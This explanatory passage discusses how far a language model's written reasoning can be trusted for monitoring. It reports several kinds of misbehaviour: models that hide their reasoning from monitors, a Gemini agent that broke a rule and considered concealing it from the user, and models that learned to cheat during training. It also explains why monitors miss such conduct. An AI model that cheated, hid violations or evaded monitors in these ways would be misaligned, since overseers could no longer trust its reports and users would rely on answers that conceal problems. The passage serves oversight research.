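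Written reasoning may also be most revealing when misbehaviour is difficult, because a complicated plan is hard to carry out without notes. A model can follow a hint that names the answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made harmful tasks hard enough that models had to reason in writing to complete them. The models then generally revealed what they were doing, and needed considerable help from the researchers to hide it. On this view, the low rates that Chen and colleagues found apply more to simple influences than to elaborate schemes.

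*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes a Google model working as an agent built from an official tutorial. After one of its tools returned something unexpected, the model recognised in its reasoning that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It broke the rule anyway and considered how to hide this. The user saw only the answer, which didn't mention the violation. This is a single example, but it shows that a polished answer can omit a problem that is visible in the model's reasoning.

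A monitor that works for one model may fail for another. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on two models that learned to cheat during training. GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before cheating, while Kimi did not. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when asked to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Greater control makes clean-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behavior, though it doesn't mean that the model is hiding anything.

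If a model's written reasoning contains a plan to cheat, a monitor has good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a plan is weak evidence that the model behaved well. Yet customers usually read the reasoning to check that they can rely on the answer, and reasoning that looks careful may reassure them even when it omits what determined the answer.

Users may not even see the original reasoning text. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complain that detailed reasoning has disappeared from one of the company's tools. A reply on Google's behalf says that the company had already removed the raw text from its programming interface, where it offers summaries instead, and that access to the raw text may become a "critical requirement" as models do more in their reasoning. A summary is easier to read, but it simplifies a text that was already incomplete. If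 it leaves out a sentence like "let's cheat", the user misses the kind of warning that makes the reasoning worth monitoring.
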